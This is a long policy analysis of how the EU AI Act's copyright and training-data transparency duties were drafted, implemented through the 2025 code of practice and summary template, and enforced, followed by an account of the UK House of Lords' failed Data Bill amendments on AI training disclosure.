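The other copyright duty had no direct precedent in Parliament's text. The leaked version required providers to adopt a policy "to respect Union copyright law" and, in particular, to identify and respect opt-outs under the EU's text and data mining exception. The final Act requires a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". Related rights belong to performers, record producers and press publishers, among others, so naming them made clear that the duty covered a label's recordings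 as well as a composer's songs. The final text also dropped the words "where applicable" from the requirement to use state-of-the-art technology to find opt-outs.

This clause is important because it refers to the opt-out. Keller thought it looked undemanding at first sight, since a company must obey copyright law whether or not it has a policy. Before the Act, a developer that ignored an opt-out risked losing the protection of the exception, and the rightsholder had to sue. Now the developer must also show the AI Office that it has a way to detect and honour opt-outs.

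The same reference was a defeat for the creators who had written in November, who had asked that the Act not mention the opt-out mechanism because it had yet to prove its "legitimacy and effectiveness". Their concern was sensible, because a law that requires developers to respect opt-outs implies that they may use everything else. Keller argued that the reference should end the dispute over whether the exception covers AI training. Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, considers the point mostly settled, though he leaves open whether the exception covers every copy that developers make along the way. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion fits that reading.

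Quintais also points out that the duties fall only on model providers. In September 2024 a Hamburg court held that the nonprofit LAION could rely on the scientific research exception when it copied a photographer's picture. LAION can supply data to commercial developers without needing a copyright policy or a summary under the Act, unless it also provides a model.

### Training outside the EU

The Act's copyright articles come with several recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 105 restates the existing rules on permission and opt-outs (European Commission, *Recital 105*).

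Under Recital 106 of the Act, any provider that puts a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the training took place. The stated aim is to stop developers gaining an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere. If the rule works as written, a company that trains in California, where it might have a fair use defence, must still honour a French newspaper's opt-out before selling its model in Paris.

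Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers models trained outside the EU. Copyright normally applies country by country, and the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* describes two readings. On the "maximalist" reading, providers must respect European opt-outs wherever they train. The "minimalist" reading limits the duty to training that EU copyright law already governs. Keller expected the recital to lead to this dispute, because legislators were trying to extend the reach of copyright rules through a law that is not itself a copyright law. The minimalist reading would largely defeat the recital's purpose, since developers could avoid the duty by training abroad.

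### Which models each duty covers

The two copyright duties, in Article 53(1)(c) and (d), apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Points (a) and (b) require technical documentation, including test results, for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from that documentation, but not from the copyright duties, if they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence. The reason given in Recital 104 is that publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or about how the developer complied with copyright law.

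This is a good argument, because people can download an open model and test it for dangerous abilities, but they can't get a list of the books it was trained on by inspecting its weights.

The safety duties cover far fewer models. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, only providers of models "with systemic risk" must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and attack. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and do significant harm. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which only the largest developers had reached at the time. Providers of open-source models with systemic risk must also meet the safety duties, and they lose their exemption from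 documentation.

In June 2023, Parliament applied its safety duties to all foundation models but its copyright summary only to generative ones. The final Act requires the summary for all general-purpose models and limits the main safety duties to those with systemic risk. A small company that publishes an open language model must therefore explain what it trained the model on, but it need not give regulators its test results unless the model is one of the most powerful.

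Safety advocates fared better than this suggests. Article 55 is meant to cover frontier models, their chief worry, and it added incident reporting, which Parliament's foundation-model article had lacked. But it omits Parliament's explicit mention of independent experts, so it leaves open who runs the tests.

It also makes sense to require copyright summaries from more companies than safety tests cover. A small image generator can take work from an illustrator as effectively as a large one, but it is much less likely to help someone attack a power grid. The three governments' resistance explains the narrower safety duties better than creative-industry lobbying does, since none of the creators' requests in November asked for weaker testing rules.

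The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which aimed to simplify compliance, but it left Article 53 unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which marks amended passages in the version of 27 July 2026, shows none in this article.

### Whom the summary serves

Under Recital 107, "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" should be able to use the training summary to exercise and enforce their rights under EU law (Holistic AI, *Recital 107*). The description of the summary that Keller quoted in December 2023 did not contain this phrase and dealt mainly with format. Legislators added the purpose before the Act became law.

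The word "including" makes copyright holders one example among several. Open Future (2024) used this wording to argue that the AI Office should design its template for everyone with a legitimate interest in training data, not only rightsholders. For example, someone who suspects that a developer has trained on their medical or personal information has rights under data protection law and could use the summary to look for likely sources.

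Safety researchers fit this description less well, because the recital connects the summary to legal rights and they usually have none to enforce. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has learned from papers on dangerous pathogens can still read the public summary, but the recital gave the AI Office little reason to ask developers about dangerous material.

Under the rest of the recital, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed"; the December version lacked the word "generally". A provider can name its main data collections and describe its other sources in prose, while taking account of trade secrets. Keller considered this a reasonable burden that would still show whether a developer had lawful access to its sources. A novelist can learn from such a summary that a developer used a particular collection of books, but may have to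 look elsewhere to find out whether it includes their novel.

Under Recital 108 of the Act, the AI Office checks that a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, without assessing that data "work-by-work" for copyright compliance. The Act gives rightsholders better information for a lawsuit, but they must still bring it themselves under ordinary copyright law.

### The governments' vote

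The member states' ambassadors still had to approve the December deal and were due to vote on 2 February 2024. Because Germany's government was one of the three that had resisted binding rules, German creative organisations wrote to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and four of his ministers on 26 January. The Copyright Initiative (2024), whose 44 associations represent more than 140,000 authors, performers and other cultural workers, joined press, publishing, film and music bodies in asking the government to approve the draft.

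On 1 February a coalition of more than 200 European creative organisations made the same request of all member states. In their letter, IFPI's *EU AI Act Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), they called the Act "a vital piece of legislation" that could set a global standard. They discussed only its duties on general-purpose models, which they described as "light-touch" and "a minimum basis" for protecting their rights, and did not mention systemic risk or the Act's rules on policing and hiring.

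The creative groups defended the whole Act to keep its copyright duties. The ambassadors could approve or reject the text but could not realistically reopen it clause by clause, so anyone who wanted the copyright duties had to support the safety duties too. Safety advocates benefited from this support because publishers, labels and film producers have contacts in national governments that safety groups mostly lack. The ambassadors approved the text unanimously. The letters probably did not decide the outcome on their own, since they arrived in the last week of long negotiations between and within governments.

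Raue's *The New AI Act and its Implications on Copyright* records that Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it in May. In April, organisations representing authors, performers and other creative workers welcomed the Act as "a first step in the right direction" in ECSA's *Joint Statement on Generative Artifical Intelligence and the EU AI Act*. Rightsholders had used almost the same words about Parliament's clause during the negotiations.

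### Lobbying and the arrival of ChatGPT

ChatGPT would probably have brought general-purpose models into the Act without help from creative groups. The original draft regulated AI by intended use, and a chatbot that can write code, essays or medical advice has no single intended use. Legislators had to solve that problem or pass a law that did not address the best-known AI product. Safety advocates and others had raised the problem earlier, but Parliament did not add detailed duties for these models until the spring after ChatGPT's release.

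The chatbot's arrival does not explain why legislators put copyright into a law about product safety. Peukert (2024) writes in *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act* that they "merged two different types of laws". Lobbying is one plausible reason, since authors' and performers' groups were pressing for rules on generative AI in the month that members of Parliament drafted the clause. However, artists and Getty Images had sued the makers of image generators that winter, and the lawsuits were prominent enough that legislators could have taken up the issue on their own. The haste that Reuters reported is consistent with either explanation.

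Recital 106 may contain the clearest trace of lobbying. During the trilogues, the twelve rightsholder associations asked for record-keeping duties on every system available in Europe, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where developers had trained or tested it. The recital uses the same words to extend the copyright policy to models trained abroad. The phrase is common in legal drafting, so the match is not proof, but both texts take the unusual step of extending EU duties to training done abroad, and for the same reason. The associations did not get the presumption of use or the work-by-work records, which would have cost developers most.

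The UK and the US faced the same chatbots and many of the same lobbies as the EU in 2023, but neither passed a comparable duty that year. The EU already had a large AI bill before Parliament, and members could add a copyright clause to it in two weeks.

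## The dispute over the EU's detailed rules

The AI Act does not specify what a provider's copyright policy should contain or how much detail its training summary needs. Two documents from July 2025 address both points. Outside experts drafted the first, a voluntary code of practice. The AI Office wrote the second, a summary template that every provider must use.

### How the code came about

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They used comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups, rightsholders and, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), AI safety experts. Creative groups and safety advocates were therefore commenting on drafts of the same document.

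The experts published a second draft in December 2024 and a third on 11 March 2025. They missed their May deadline and finished on 10 July, three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models took effect. Members of the European Parliament complained that nobody had consulted them on significant late changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full text, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

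The code has three separately authored chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, and the transparency chapter contains a form on which developers document their models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) calls it by far the longest of the three, with ten commitments that include analysing systemic risks and reporting on safeguards.

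A company that signs and follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and the European Commission will mainly check whether the company is keeping its commitments. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the code suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the company's own measures with those in the code, and warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

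### What signatories promise on copyright

Alexander Peukert, the legal scholar who had observed that the Act merges two types of law, led the work on copyright with Céline Castets-Renard. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), sets out five measures.

A signatory to the code must set out its copyright policy in a single document and put people in charge of it. It does not have to publish the policy, but the code encourages it to publish a summary.

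The next two measures govern crawlers. Crawlers may not get around paywalls, and they must skip websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit. Signatories must honour other machine-readable opt-outs, such as a notice embedded in an image file, only if a standards body has adopted the protocol, or if rightsholders already use it widely and the two sides have generally agreed on it in talks at EU level.

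Under the fourth measure, signatories must install proportionate safeguards to stop their models' output from unlawfully reproducing training content, and must forbid infringing uses in their terms. Under the fifth, they must give rightsholders a point of contact and deal with complaints within a reasonable time.

A company can keep all these promises and still lose a copyright case, because the chapter describes what counts as having a copyright policy, which the AI Act requires, and leaves questions of infringement to the courts.

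### "No Code would be better"

On 28 March 2025, 38 organisations rejected the third draft of the Code. Their statement, published by AEPO-ARTIS (2025), which represents performers' collecting societies, ended: "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." The signatories included the IFPI, film producers, newspaper publishers, and unions of musicians, actors and journalists. The European Music Managers Alliance signed alongside the labels' associations, and a year later it organised the complaint against the labels' AI deals.

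The groups' main complaint was about opt-outs. Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* that robots.txt was the only opt-out method the draft treated as binding, and that many crawlers ignored it. The groups also objected that developers no longer had to be open about how they handled opt-outs.

On most of these points, the final text moved towards the rightsholders. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) required developers to make "reasonable efforts" to keep their crawlers off pirate sites and "best efforts" to honour opt-outs other than robots.txt. The final version drops both phrases. The draft suggested publishing information about crawlers as one way to keep rightsholders informed, and the final version makes this a commitment, with automatic notice of any changes.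 The draft covered only models that "repeatedly" produced infringing output, but the final version omits that word. Developers can also no longer refuse complaints as excessive, though they may still disregard one that is manifestly unfounded or repeats a complaint they have already answered.

Rightsholders lost one important measure. The third draft would have required developers who obtained scraped data from others to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector's crawler had obeyed robots.txt. The final chapter replaced this requirement with a reminder that copyright law still applies to such data. Since the Act's copyright duties do not cover independent collectors such as LAION, a collector can ignore a photographer's opt-out and pass the pictures to a developer without either of them breaking the code.

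The March statement was probably one of several causes of the changes, since any participant could comment on the draft. Developers' lobbyists agreed about the direction of the changes, however. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European office told IAPP that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse, while those on safety had become more streamlined.

### What the template discloses

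The AI Office developed the template separately from the code, after a 2024 consultation that drew more than 430 responses. Creativity Works!'s *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (2025) criticised the draft in May, arguing that it would make it easy for developers to circumvent the law. The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July.

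| Part of the summary | What the provider publishes | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model name and release date; media used; languages; latest collection date; size of each medium in one of three ranges | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name of and link to each "large" dataset; general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
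| Licensed datasets | Whether it has any, and in which media | Names of licensors; works covered |
| Other private datasets | Names already known to the public; general description of the others | Names not publicly known |
| Scraped websites | Crawlers, their behaviour and the dates; kinds of site; top 10% of domains | Remaining domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | Personal data |
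| Synthetic data | Models that generated the data, with less detail on unreleased ones | The generated data |
| Other sources, such as digitised print | Description in prose | List of titles |
| Data processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Confidential details of the filters |

The size ranges are broad. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it can be ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

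Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each, so one that scraped 10 million domains must list a million. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scraped 20,000 domains or more lists only 1,000. Large news sites should appear on most lists, but a local paper or an illustrator's portfolio may have too little material to qualify.

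The list also omits any site whose pages reached the developer through Common Crawl, because the template classes Common Crawl as a public dataset. A publisher may therefore see Common Crawl named in the summary but not its own domain, and would have to search Common Crawl's archive for its pages. Even if it found them, it could not be sure that the developer had kept them, because a developer that used only part of a dataset has to describe only in general terms how it selected that part.

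A public dataset counts as "large" if it exceeds 3% of all the public data the developer used in the same medium. Because the threshold is relative, a collection of pirated novels can fall below it if the developer also used an enormous web archive. The developer can then cover the novels in a general description, although to novelists they may be the most important part of the model's training data.

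Safety researchers also have a legitimate interest in the summary. The European Commission lists the freedom of scientists among the interests the summary serves, and expects academics to use it to examine the risks associated with training data. But the summary's field on filtering covers only illegal content, such as terrorist material, child sexual abuse images and unauthorised copies. A paper on making a virus more transmissible is usually legal, so a developer need not disclose whether it removed such papers before training.

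### The argument over trade secrets

On 30 July 2025, all 38 signatories of the March statement and two more organisations rejected the code, the template and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) called the package "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives" and urged Parliament and the member states to challenge it.

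The statement proposed no alternative wording, but one signatory, News Media Europe, made specific demands. Jensen (2026), in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, reports that it wanted developers to list every domain they had scraped and to itemise licensed and unlicensed datasets. It also wanted them to be required to answer rightsholders' enquiries, with deadlines and penalties. The Commission had only recommended that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they had trained on a domain they had not listed.

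The Commission defends the template partly by pointing to the word "summary", and argues that a list of individual works would go beyond the general overview that Recital 107 describes. It also cites trade secrets, and the template does not reveal how developers select and combine their data. The template includes little about licensed data because the rightsholders concerned have signed the contracts.

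Developers thought the rules already went too far. Google signed the code but raised concerns about trade secrets and competitiveness, according to Digital Watch's *Creative industries raise concerns over the EU AI Act*.

Developers have the strongest case for keeping secret the proportions of each source and the filters they apply, because a rival could copy a successful mixture. The case is weaker for the names of public websites. A site's owner can often see a crawler's visits in the server logs, and the Commission already requires developers to name the largest tenth of domains. Naming more would take little extra work, since developers must rank all the domains anyway to find that tenth, but listing individual works would be much harder.

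The Commission's reasoning on licensed data does not account for session musicians and songwriters, who usually have not signed the licence. The summary will show them that the developer licensed some audio, but not from which label. Musicians' unions and artists' managers therefore had good reason to oppose this part of the template, though the labels that signed the same statement had less reason to do so.

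### Would rejecting the code have cost the safety chapter?

The organisations behind the March statement asked for the whole code to be withheld unless the drafters improved it substantially. They did not mention the safety chapter.

Rejecting the code would not have removed the safety duties, which come from the Act itself. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could set "common rules" in an implementing act, a binding measure under an existing law. These rules would have covered companies that refused a voluntary code. Safety advocates might have preferred them if the Commission had kept the experts' work.

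The more likely loss was time and detail. Officials would have had to turn a long technical document into law while developers and the US government lobbied them to require less. In the meantime, each developer would have decided for itself how to assess a systemic risk. The harm would have been smaller in the first year, because the Commission could not fine anyone before August 2026. Separate teams had written the chapters, so the Commission could also have tried to approve the safety chapter alone, but there is no sign that anyone proposed this.

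Meyer reported that some of the legislators who had negotiated the Act also criticised the third draft, days before the rightsholders' statement, warning that it heavily weakened the requirement to test models for systemic risks. The Commission told both groups that the code was a compromise and said it would judge the final version. Both groups pressed the drafters to reopen the text, but they campaigned separately. Many rightsholders could do without a code because they could still sue for infringement, whereas the legislators wanted a stronger one because no court case could replace testing before release.

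Rightsholders got firmer wording in the final version. The safety section went from 16 commitments to 10, though some may have been merged rather than dropped. There is no public evidence that the drafters traded safety measures for copyright ones.

### Which companies signed

The Commission named 26 companies as early signatories to the code on 1 August 2025. According to Euronews (2025), they included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

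Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted by Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, it said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "an over-reach". It must still meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties and show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

Anthropic also appears among the full signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek do not. The list shrank from 28 names in April 2026 to 21 in September. Eight little-known companies disappeared from it and one joined, while the large developers stayed. The total is a weak indicator of safety, since many signatories are small firms whose models carry no systemic risk.

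xAI's case suggests that putting copyright and safety in one document did little harm, because companies could sign the chapters separately. If the Commission had required companies to sign the whole document, xAI might have refused the safety chapter because of its objections to the copyright rules. Combining them may also have helped rightsholders, since a company that wanted the full legal benefit of signing had to accept the copyright chapter. All the large developers that signed, apart from xAI, did so. It is impossible to tell how many of them would have signed a separate copyright code.

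Meta objected to the code as a whole, so neither arrangement persuaded it to sign. Its refusal is a loss for both sides, and especially for safety advocates because Meta has released the weights of many of its models.

### Enforcement from August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The same maximum fine applies whether a developer fails to publish its training summary or neglects its safety duties. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

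The digital omnibus, the EU's simplification package, left both the copyright duties and these powers in place. Its best-known proposal would delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, this does not directly affect enforcement against model providers. Staffing may limit enforcement more than the omnibus does. A study by the organisation Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

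If the AI Office is short of staff, creative groups and safety advocates could end up competing for its time, even though the rules they support do not conflict. The office must check training summaries and copyright policies from every provider while also evaluating the most dangerous models. It does not have to verify individual works, which limits the copyright workload. But an official will still have to read every complaint that a summary is too vague, and rightsholders have more lawyers to write such complaints than safety advocates do.

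### Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament responded to the criticism on 10 March 2026 with a resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the laws that Parliament wants.

Members called on the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption of use, which rightsholder associations had sought without success in 2023. If a developer failed to meet its transparency duties, a court would assume that it had used a rightsholder's work unless the developer proved otherwise, and a developer that lost the case would pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. Parliament also wanted to bar models from the EU market if their developers had not followed EU copyright law, wherever the training took place.

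The resolution is less consistent on disclosure. Its preamble calls for an itemised list of every protected work used for training or retrieval, and says this information is not a trade secret. The operative part asks for "transparency and source documentation" and calls on the Commission to take trade secrets into account. Under the operative part, the information would go to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office. If the intermediary then notified rightsholders, as the preamble suggests, an illustrator would not have to read every developer's summary, and developers could keep sensitive details out of public view.

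Parliament criticised the code less harshly than the coalitions had in their joint statements. It welcomed the copyright chapter's "direction of travel", noted remaining shortcomings and asked for regular updates. It also repeated the coalitions' doubtful claim that the creative industries account for 6.9% of GDP.

The resolution's preamble warns that replacing human creation with AI content poses "an existential risk to European society and democracy". Safety advocates often use "existential" to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of control, but the resolution is concerned with truth, culture and the news. Its proposals cover copyright, the press, deepfakes and labels, but not the testing of dangerous models.

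### Reopening the copyright directive

Rightsholders have since turned to the 2019 directive, the source of the text and data mining exception and its opt-out. On 29 September 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on possible copyright reforms. *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur* (2026), from the French trade publication Satellifacts, reported that the Commission was considering "targeted changes" to the law. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) lists AI, live-event piracy, payments to performers and scientific research among the topics. The consultation closed on 3 November, the day Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's top court that the existing exception generally covers AI training.

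His opinion may strengthen the demand for legislation, since rightsholders who cannot persuade courts to read the exception more narrowly have to ask legislators to change the law. On 17 November, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that eleven governments wanted the Commission to propose legislation protecting copyright in the age of AI. Germany had resisted binding rules on foundation models in 2023.

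Critics of strict copyright also want changes. In *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. Like Parliament, it favours an official EU register of opt-outs. However, it would fund open information through a levy that gave creators no individual right to payment. Parliament insists that rightsholders negotiate their own price and opposes any flat fee for a global training licence.

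## The UK Data Bill and the fight for disclosure

Since the AI Act, European rightsholders have argued over how detailed its required summary of training data should be. In the UK, developers have no duty to publish such a summary. British creative groups tried to create that duty in 2025 by amending the Data Bill, which dealt with other matters. The House of Lords backed them several times, but the government kept the duty out of the law.

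### The consultation

The UK government consulted on copyright and AI from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. According to its later report, the consultation offered four options. Option 0 left the law unchanged. Option 1 strengthened copyright by requiring a licence in all cases. Option 2 created a broad exception for data mining. Option 3, which ministers preferred, combined a data mining exception with an opt-out and transparency measures.

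Under Option 3, developers would get the exception but would have to give rightsholders some information about what they had used. Creative groups wanted the information without the exception. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025) argued that existing law already protected creators, who struggled to assert their rights mainly because they could not find out which individual works developers had used.

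Some academics also opposed the opt-out. In the University of Cambridge's *Forcing UK creatives to ‘opt out’ of AI training* (2025), researchers in economics, policy and machine learning warned that the work of opting out would fall unfairly on new artists.

### Why a data bill

Ministers did not intend to legislate on copyright until they had finished with the consultation, and they had postponed the AI bill that campaigners might otherwise have amended. The Data (Use and Access) Bill was already before Parliament. It covered digital identity checks, a register of underground pipes and cables, and "smart data" schemes, which let customers share their records with other companies, as open banking does.

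The bill suited the campaigners because it started in the House of Lords, where no party has a majority. The Parliament Acts, which allow the Commons to pass some bills without the Lords' consent, do not apply to bills that start in the Lords. If the two Houses could not agree, the government would lose the bill and have to begin again.

Baroness Kidron, a film director who sits as a crossbencher (a peer with no party), led the effort. She had proposed a copyright amendment to an earlier bill on digital markets while Labour was in opposition. On 2 June 2025, Kidron reminded the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, that in January 2024 Jones had hoped the earlier bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*).

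Ministers said that the data bill was the wrong place for copyright. Kidron replied that the government had promoted it as a way to unlock the power of data for economic growth, and that the parliamentary clerks had no objection. Her first amendment of May 2025 treated information about training data as a kind of "business data", which the bill already allowed ministers to make companies publish.

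### How the Commons and the Lords settle a disagreement

A bill becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text. If the Commons rejects a Lords amendment, the bill returns to the Lords, and the two Houses send it back and forth until one gives way or they compromise. Members call this ping-pong. At each stage a House can accept the other's version, insist on its own, or offer a new amendment "in lieu". If both Houses keep insisting on their own versions of the disputed text, the bill normally falls.

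The Commons also has financial privilege, its long-standing claim to control taxes and public spending. It can reject a Lords amendment simply because the amendment would cost public money. By convention, the Lords does not then insist on the same amendment but may offer a different one. Kidron complained that the test set "a very low bar", and almost any rule that officials must enforce would meet it.

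### The amendments

Peers first added transparency clauses to the bill before it went to the Commons. The government removed them in a Commons committee in March 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*. In May the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins tried to restore them but lost by 287 votes to 88.

Commons Amendment 49 deleted the last of these clauses, so Kidron's replacements had the same number with a letter added. The Lords voted on three of them between 12 May and 2 June. The texts appear in House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*.

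| | 49B (12 May) | 49D (19 May) | 49F (2 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ministers must do | Make regulations | Make regulations | Make a statement and publish a draft bill |
| What copyright owners would learn | All their individual works in the data; the name, operator and purposes of each crawler | Which of their works the developer used, and how it obtained them | As in 49D, plus the third parties that supplied the data |
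| Enforcement | Required, with financial penalties | Optional | Required in the draft bill, method left open |
| Deadline | Draft regulations within 12 months of the Act | Draft regulations within six months of a government report | Within three months of the same report |
| Lords vote | 272 to 125 | 287 to 118 | 242 to 116 |
| Ground of rejection | Financial privilege | Financial privilege | No financial objection; ministers said it would prejudge their consultation |

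All three amendments would have applied to any company whose AI service had many UK users or was aimed at them, wherever the company had trained the model. They covered both the training data and material that a chatbot retrieves after training.

Amendment 49B was the strictest version. It would have let copyright owners identify every work of theirs that a developer had used, which goes well beyond the EU's template. It would also have required developers to publish the information, so researchers and journalists could have read it too. The later versions would have required developers only to provide information to copyright owners, which made the duty less useful to anyone else with an interest in training data, including safety evaluators.

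The Commons rejected 49B because it "would involve charges on public funds" and gave no further reason. Kidron's replacement, 49D, removed the part most likely to cost money by letting ministers choose whether to enforce the regulations at all. It also dropped the crawler disclosures and let ministers wait to make the regulations until after the report they had already agreed to write. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron told peers on 19 May that regulations would follow within 18 months of the bill becoming law. PYMNTS reported that peers backed 49D by a larger majority than the week before. The Commons rejected 49D with the same sentence, though the financial objection was weaker now that enforcement was optional.

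49F placed no duty on developers. It called for a draft bill, which Parliament would examine but the government would not have to introduce. Unlike the earlier versions, it also called for the names of third parties that supplied data. This would have helped a photographer whose pictures reached a developer through a collector such as LAION, a route that the EU's code of practice largely does not cover. Kidron described 49F as a "just in case" measure and said the government should have accepted 49D.

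On 3 June the Commons rejected Amendment 49F by 317 votes to 185 (Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025)). The Commons did not invoke financial privilege this time, so the two sides had to argue about the policy itself.

### Who voted for the amendments

The Lords majorities crossed party lines but relied on the opposition. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), the official record of the first vote, lists 156 Conservatives, 53 Liberal Democrats, 39 crossbenchers and seven Labour peers for 49B. By 2 June the Conservative vote had fallen to 95, while 57 crossbenchers supported 49F, according to the UK Parliament record. Again, only seven Labour peers voted against their government.

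The pressure on Labour peers increased on 4 June, when the Lords had to decide whether to insist on 49F. Jones warned that insisting could bring down the whole bill and said this would be unprecedented. Kidron answered that only the Commons could kill the bill, because this was the first time the Lords had insisted on any of the amendments. She promised to accept whatever the Commons did next. Lord Russell of Liverpool added that 14 bills that began in the Lords had gone through three or more rounds of ping-pong since 1997.

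Two Labour peers who had been sympathetic to Kidron withdrew their support, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief. Lord Knight said the bill was important and "perilously close" to being lost, and cited its provisions on coroners, deepfake pornography and data transfers with the EU. Lord Brennan of Canton, who had voted for amendments 49B and 49F, said the Lords should now yield to the elected House.

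Brennan also warned that the major record labels were negotiating with music generators such as Suno, and that musicians, writers and visual artists would be left out of the talks. Artists' organisations were making much the same complaint by June 2026. A disclosure law might have let songwriters find out that a developer had used their work, but it would not have given them a share of any fee.

Peers insisted on 49F despite these defections. On 10 June the Commons rejected it again but offered its own amendments, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions tagged ‘Data (Use and Access) Bill (2025)’*. That avoided a deadlock, and the Lords accepted the bill the next day.

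### The ministers' case

Jones began by pointing out that the bill did not weaken copyright. Works in the UK remained protected unless an existing exception applied or their owners had given permission. Kidron agreed, but said the law was unenforceable because "what you cannot see you cannot enforce".

Jones also argued that copyright and AI was a single policy with many connected parts. Transparency makes licensing possible, and licensing is how creators get paid, so ministers wanted to settle all three together. "Jumping the gun on one issue will hamstring us", she told peers, especially since developers work internationally and no other government had found an adequate solution. She predicted that regulations on single issues would accumulate and leave the AI and creative industries less certain.

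The information that rightsholders need depends partly on the rule they are trying to enforce. Under an opt-out, they need to know whether a developer detected their objection, and under a licensing rule, whether the developer used their work. But in either case the developer would have to record where its data came from. Ministers could have required those records and left the details for later, which is roughly what amendment 49D proposed.

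Ministers' argument about enforcement was weaker. After the Commons rejected amendment 49B on grounds of cost, Kidron made enforcement optional. Jones then told peers that transparency requirements would not work without effective enforcement. In the Commons, her colleague Chris Bryant asked what use transparency was if a company could refuse to comply. A peer who is also a visual artist replied that some companies would comply anyway, and that a clear rule would put pressure on the rest. Kidron complained that ministers had found one version too comprehensive and the next not comprehensive enough, and had never drafted one themselves.

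Ministers also said that 49F would prejudge the consultation. Jones asked what peers would tell the 11,500 people who had responded if Parliament had already written the result into law. Kidron replied that most of them wanted the government to act at once. Jones's procedural objection was fair, but 49F would have left ministers to design the legislation, requiring only that creators be able to find out about the use of their work.

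Jones said neither plan would work quickly, since the government would publish its reports within 12 months and 49D would take 18. She told peers that ministers would then bring forward comprehensive proposals. Lady Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat peer and broadcaster, said she had heard ministers promise changes "later" throughout her 15 years in the House, and that the changes never came.

### What disclosure could have achieved

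Peers repeatedly described unlicensed training as theft, and Kidron said that disclosure would give creators and courts the information needed to enforce UK law. Her claim overstated what the amendments could do. Because the large developers say they train abroad, a British novelist would have had better evidence for a lawsuit but would probably have had to bring it in a foreign court. Disclosure would have helped more with licence negotiations and with retrieval, since a chatbot answering British users may copy articles in the UK.

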